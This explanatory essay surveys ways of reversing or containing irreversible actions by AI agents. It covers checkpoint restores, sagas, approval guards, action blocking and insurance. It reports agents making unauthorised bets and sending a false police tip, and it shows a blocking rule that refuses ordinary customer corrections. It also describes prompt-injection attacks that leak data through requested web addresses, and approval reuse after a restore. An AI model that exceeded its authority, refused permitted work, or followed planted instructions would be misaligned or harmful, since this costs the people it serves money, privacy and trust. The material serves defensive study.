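A saved copy can restore only what its owner controls, and it sometimes fails to restore even that. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. An owner therefore needs to test recovery in the software that the agent will use.

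In a database test, the tool made its change permanent before returning a result, so the usual undo command could not reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi could restore the old value only because they had saved it beforehand.

The software that runs many AI agents also saves their state at checkpoints and restores it after a crash. This is convenient for an agent that writes text but dangerous for one that makes payments. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent sends Bob $500 with a newly generated reference number. A service that Bob controls then returns a faulty response that crashes the agent, and the software restores it to its state just before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it pays again with a new reference number. The bank would have rejected a repeat of the old number, but it accepts the new one, and Bob receives a total of $1,000.

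Zheng and colleagues used a simulated bank to test whether an agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B would repeat a payment after being restored from a checkpoint. It did so in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. They had deliberately placed the checkpoint where restoring it would cause problems, so the result doesn't indicate how often agents pay twice in practice. But they also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

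Someone who can restore an agent to an earlier state can misuse that ability to reuse an approval. For example, a manager might approve the deletion of one customer's data, which the agent carries out. A dishonest employee could then restore the agent to the moment after the approval and tell it to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of approvals that agents had already used.

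Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that keeps a similar record of every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares the agent's new request with the record. If the purpose is the same, the agent gets the old result back and no money moves. If the request differs, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not built or tested ACRFence. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks resume interrupted work and offers a repair for the part that saves checkpoints.

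A developer could prevent the simplest duplicates more easily by having ordinary software create the reference number before the checkpoint and attach it to every retry.

### Cancelling steps in reverse order

When a task involves several companies, no single saved copy covers it, but an agent may be able to cancel each step separately. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this method for databases. A job that ran for hours would lock the records it used, and everybody else had to wait. They proposed splitting such a job into small transactions that each take effect immediately, and giving each transaction *T* a compensating transaction *C*. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

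T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything succeeds)

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the job stops after step *j*, and the system compensates in reverse)

Steps should be undone in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem also warn against restoring the old value, which can erase someone else's work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. For example, if a flight has 80 reservations and a saga adds one before another customer books, cancelling the saga's reservation should reduce the count from 82 to 81, not restore the original 80.

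If the system releases records early, others can see and use a result that it later cancels. The system must also store the instructions for each compensating step safely, because a crash could otherwise leave a job half-finished with no way to cancel it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas for groups of AI agents that plan and book travel. Before anything goes wrong, the system records booking numbers, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on which. Suppose the agents pay $900 for a flight, $600 for a hotel in Berlin and $80 for a train to Cologne, then find no hotel in Cologne. They cancel the bookings in reverse order. The train is non-refundable, the hotel refunds everything, and the airline keeps $150, so the failed trip costs $230. They would have lost nothing if they had looked for the Cologne hotel first, so agents should secure the booking most likely to fail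 before they pay for anything they can't fully cancel.

Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems without live bookings. In one, a group of friends had to reach a wedding, and at 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leaving for the airport just after 1 p.m., although the original plan had him there by 12:40. An agent that loses track of finished steps can't tell which ones to compensate for. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a log outside the model is still worth keeping because it takes little effort. The tests don't show whether airlines and hotels would accept cancellations, a decision no planner controls.

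### Asking a person before the final step

An owner can also require approval before an action that would be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi studied 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They worked out where several approval rules would have paused the agent, without rerunning it. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action in 29 of these.

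| Rule | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard requires confirmation before every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page counts as such an action, because an agent can hide stolen data in the address it requests. All 11 extra catches depend on this rule. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. The guard is therefore good at catching one kind of leak, but its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would stop other attacks.

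The number of requests is a bigger problem. The guard would have asked about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded would have finished without a request. People who get this many requests may start to approve them by habit. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, a person sees roughly 1,600 harmless requests for each harmful one. If they approve nine out of ten harmful requests, a guard that flags all 29 attacks will stop about three. The replay couldn't measure how often people would approve harmful requests, because nobody had to answer them.

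Saving copies of files removed only one request from the harmless runs. Approved lists would probably help more, since the tests used an empty one and most companies pay the same suppliers repeatedly. Holding payments in escrow can also replace some questions. The agent places the order immediately, and a person reviews the held payments once a day, when $50,000 for machine parts would stand out among bills of $5,000. If the reviewer neglects this check, however, every held payment goes through.

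### Refusing whatever has no known way back

Software can refuse an irreversible action without asking anybody. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, wrote tables by hand that specify which of an agent's tools can undo which others. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these tables for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

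reversibility of the sequence = lowest score of any step in it

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or the result is below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination and compared average task scores, which also range from 0 to 1.

POLAR raised the score in only eight of the 18 combinations. It helped most with weaker models on the airline tasks, where four of the six improved by 0.11 to 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, rose from 0.291 to 0.473. Stronger models often scored lower with POLAR, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks.

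At the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which have effects outside the shop's database. Customers also use these actions to correct bad purchases. A rule against irreversible actions can thus prevent people from fixing earlier mistakes, because the correction may be irreversible too.

Even the airline results are weak evidence for the search itself. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed every way of reversing a change from the airline's tables, so POLAR refused almost all changes. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may have done better because POLAR blocked their changes. Task scores also don't measure harm, so the study can't establish how many damaging actions POLAR prevented.

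### Paying for failures in advance

Escrow can't protect money that an agent needs to do its job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. The customer can keep the agent's fee in escrow, but the agent must have the $10,000 to trade.

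For such jobs, ARS adds an underwriter, who accepts the risk of a loss in return for a premium. Hua and colleagues give the example of a $10 exchange. The customer pays a premium of $0.20, and the company providing the agent deposits $1 as collateral. If the customer's own agent arranged the job, either the customer or the underwriter must also approve the release of the $10. If the trading agent then loses all of it through a failure that the policy covers, $1 of the loss is paid from the collateral and the underwriter pays the other $9. At that premium, the underwriter loses money if this happens more than about once in 45 jobs.

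According to *RAILS* (2026), a job under a standard of this kind ends when the provider receives its fee, the customer gets a refund, the provider forfeits its collateral, or the underwriter pays a claim. None of these outcomes recovers the lost $10 from whoever now has it.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they chose for the test and did not estimate from real agents. The underwriter set the premium with this formula:

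premium = estimated chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure, one of the collateral rules tested requires a deposit of about $38. The premium is then about $9.34 before loading, an extra charge for costs and profit.

With perfect risk estimates and no loading, 44.6% of customers bought cover and customers' losses fell by 61%. When the loading doubled the premium, only 12.6% bought it and losses fell by 24%. These figures leave out the premiums, so they overstate how much better off customers were. Some of the improvement came from collateral, which prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures because some providers refused to deposit it and the job did not go ahead.

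The underwriter lost 1,412 when it added no loading to its premiums. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that a fair premium can't cover rare large losses. But under their formula an underwriter with perfect estimates breaks even on average, so the shortfall was bad luck in a single run, though it is still a good reason to hold reserves.

Poor risk estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter missed all of the risk, it charged nothing for cover, 82% of customers took it, and the underwriter lost 67,483. Under similar conditions, customers' losses fell by as much as 91%, but only because the simulated underwriter kept paying after it ran out of money. Hua and colleagues accept that pricing the risk is harder than moving the money. Nobody has a long record of failures for agents whose models change every few months.

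If underwriters can build such a record, they may also help agents' owners learn from each other's mistakes. A single company that loses $10,000 may never discover that others made the same mistake, but an underwriter that pays for it at 50 companies has a reason to find the cause and charge less to owners who fix it.

### What stays out of reach

None of these methods can take back information that somebody has read. A hold on outgoing messages gives the sender time to cancel one, but once the hold ends, only compensation is left, and Hua and colleagues note that privacy harm and defamation have no agreed price. Compensation is also the only remedy left after a collision in orbit or a serious injury.

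Some actions are too urgent to hold or send for approval. One Starlink satellite had less than five hours' warning of a close pass, so a day's delay would have been more dangerous than a mistaken maneuver.

A hold also doesn't help with a mistake that nobody notices before the hold ends. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. Holding every tip for that long would have stopped this one, but it would also have delayed every genuine tip by more than two months.
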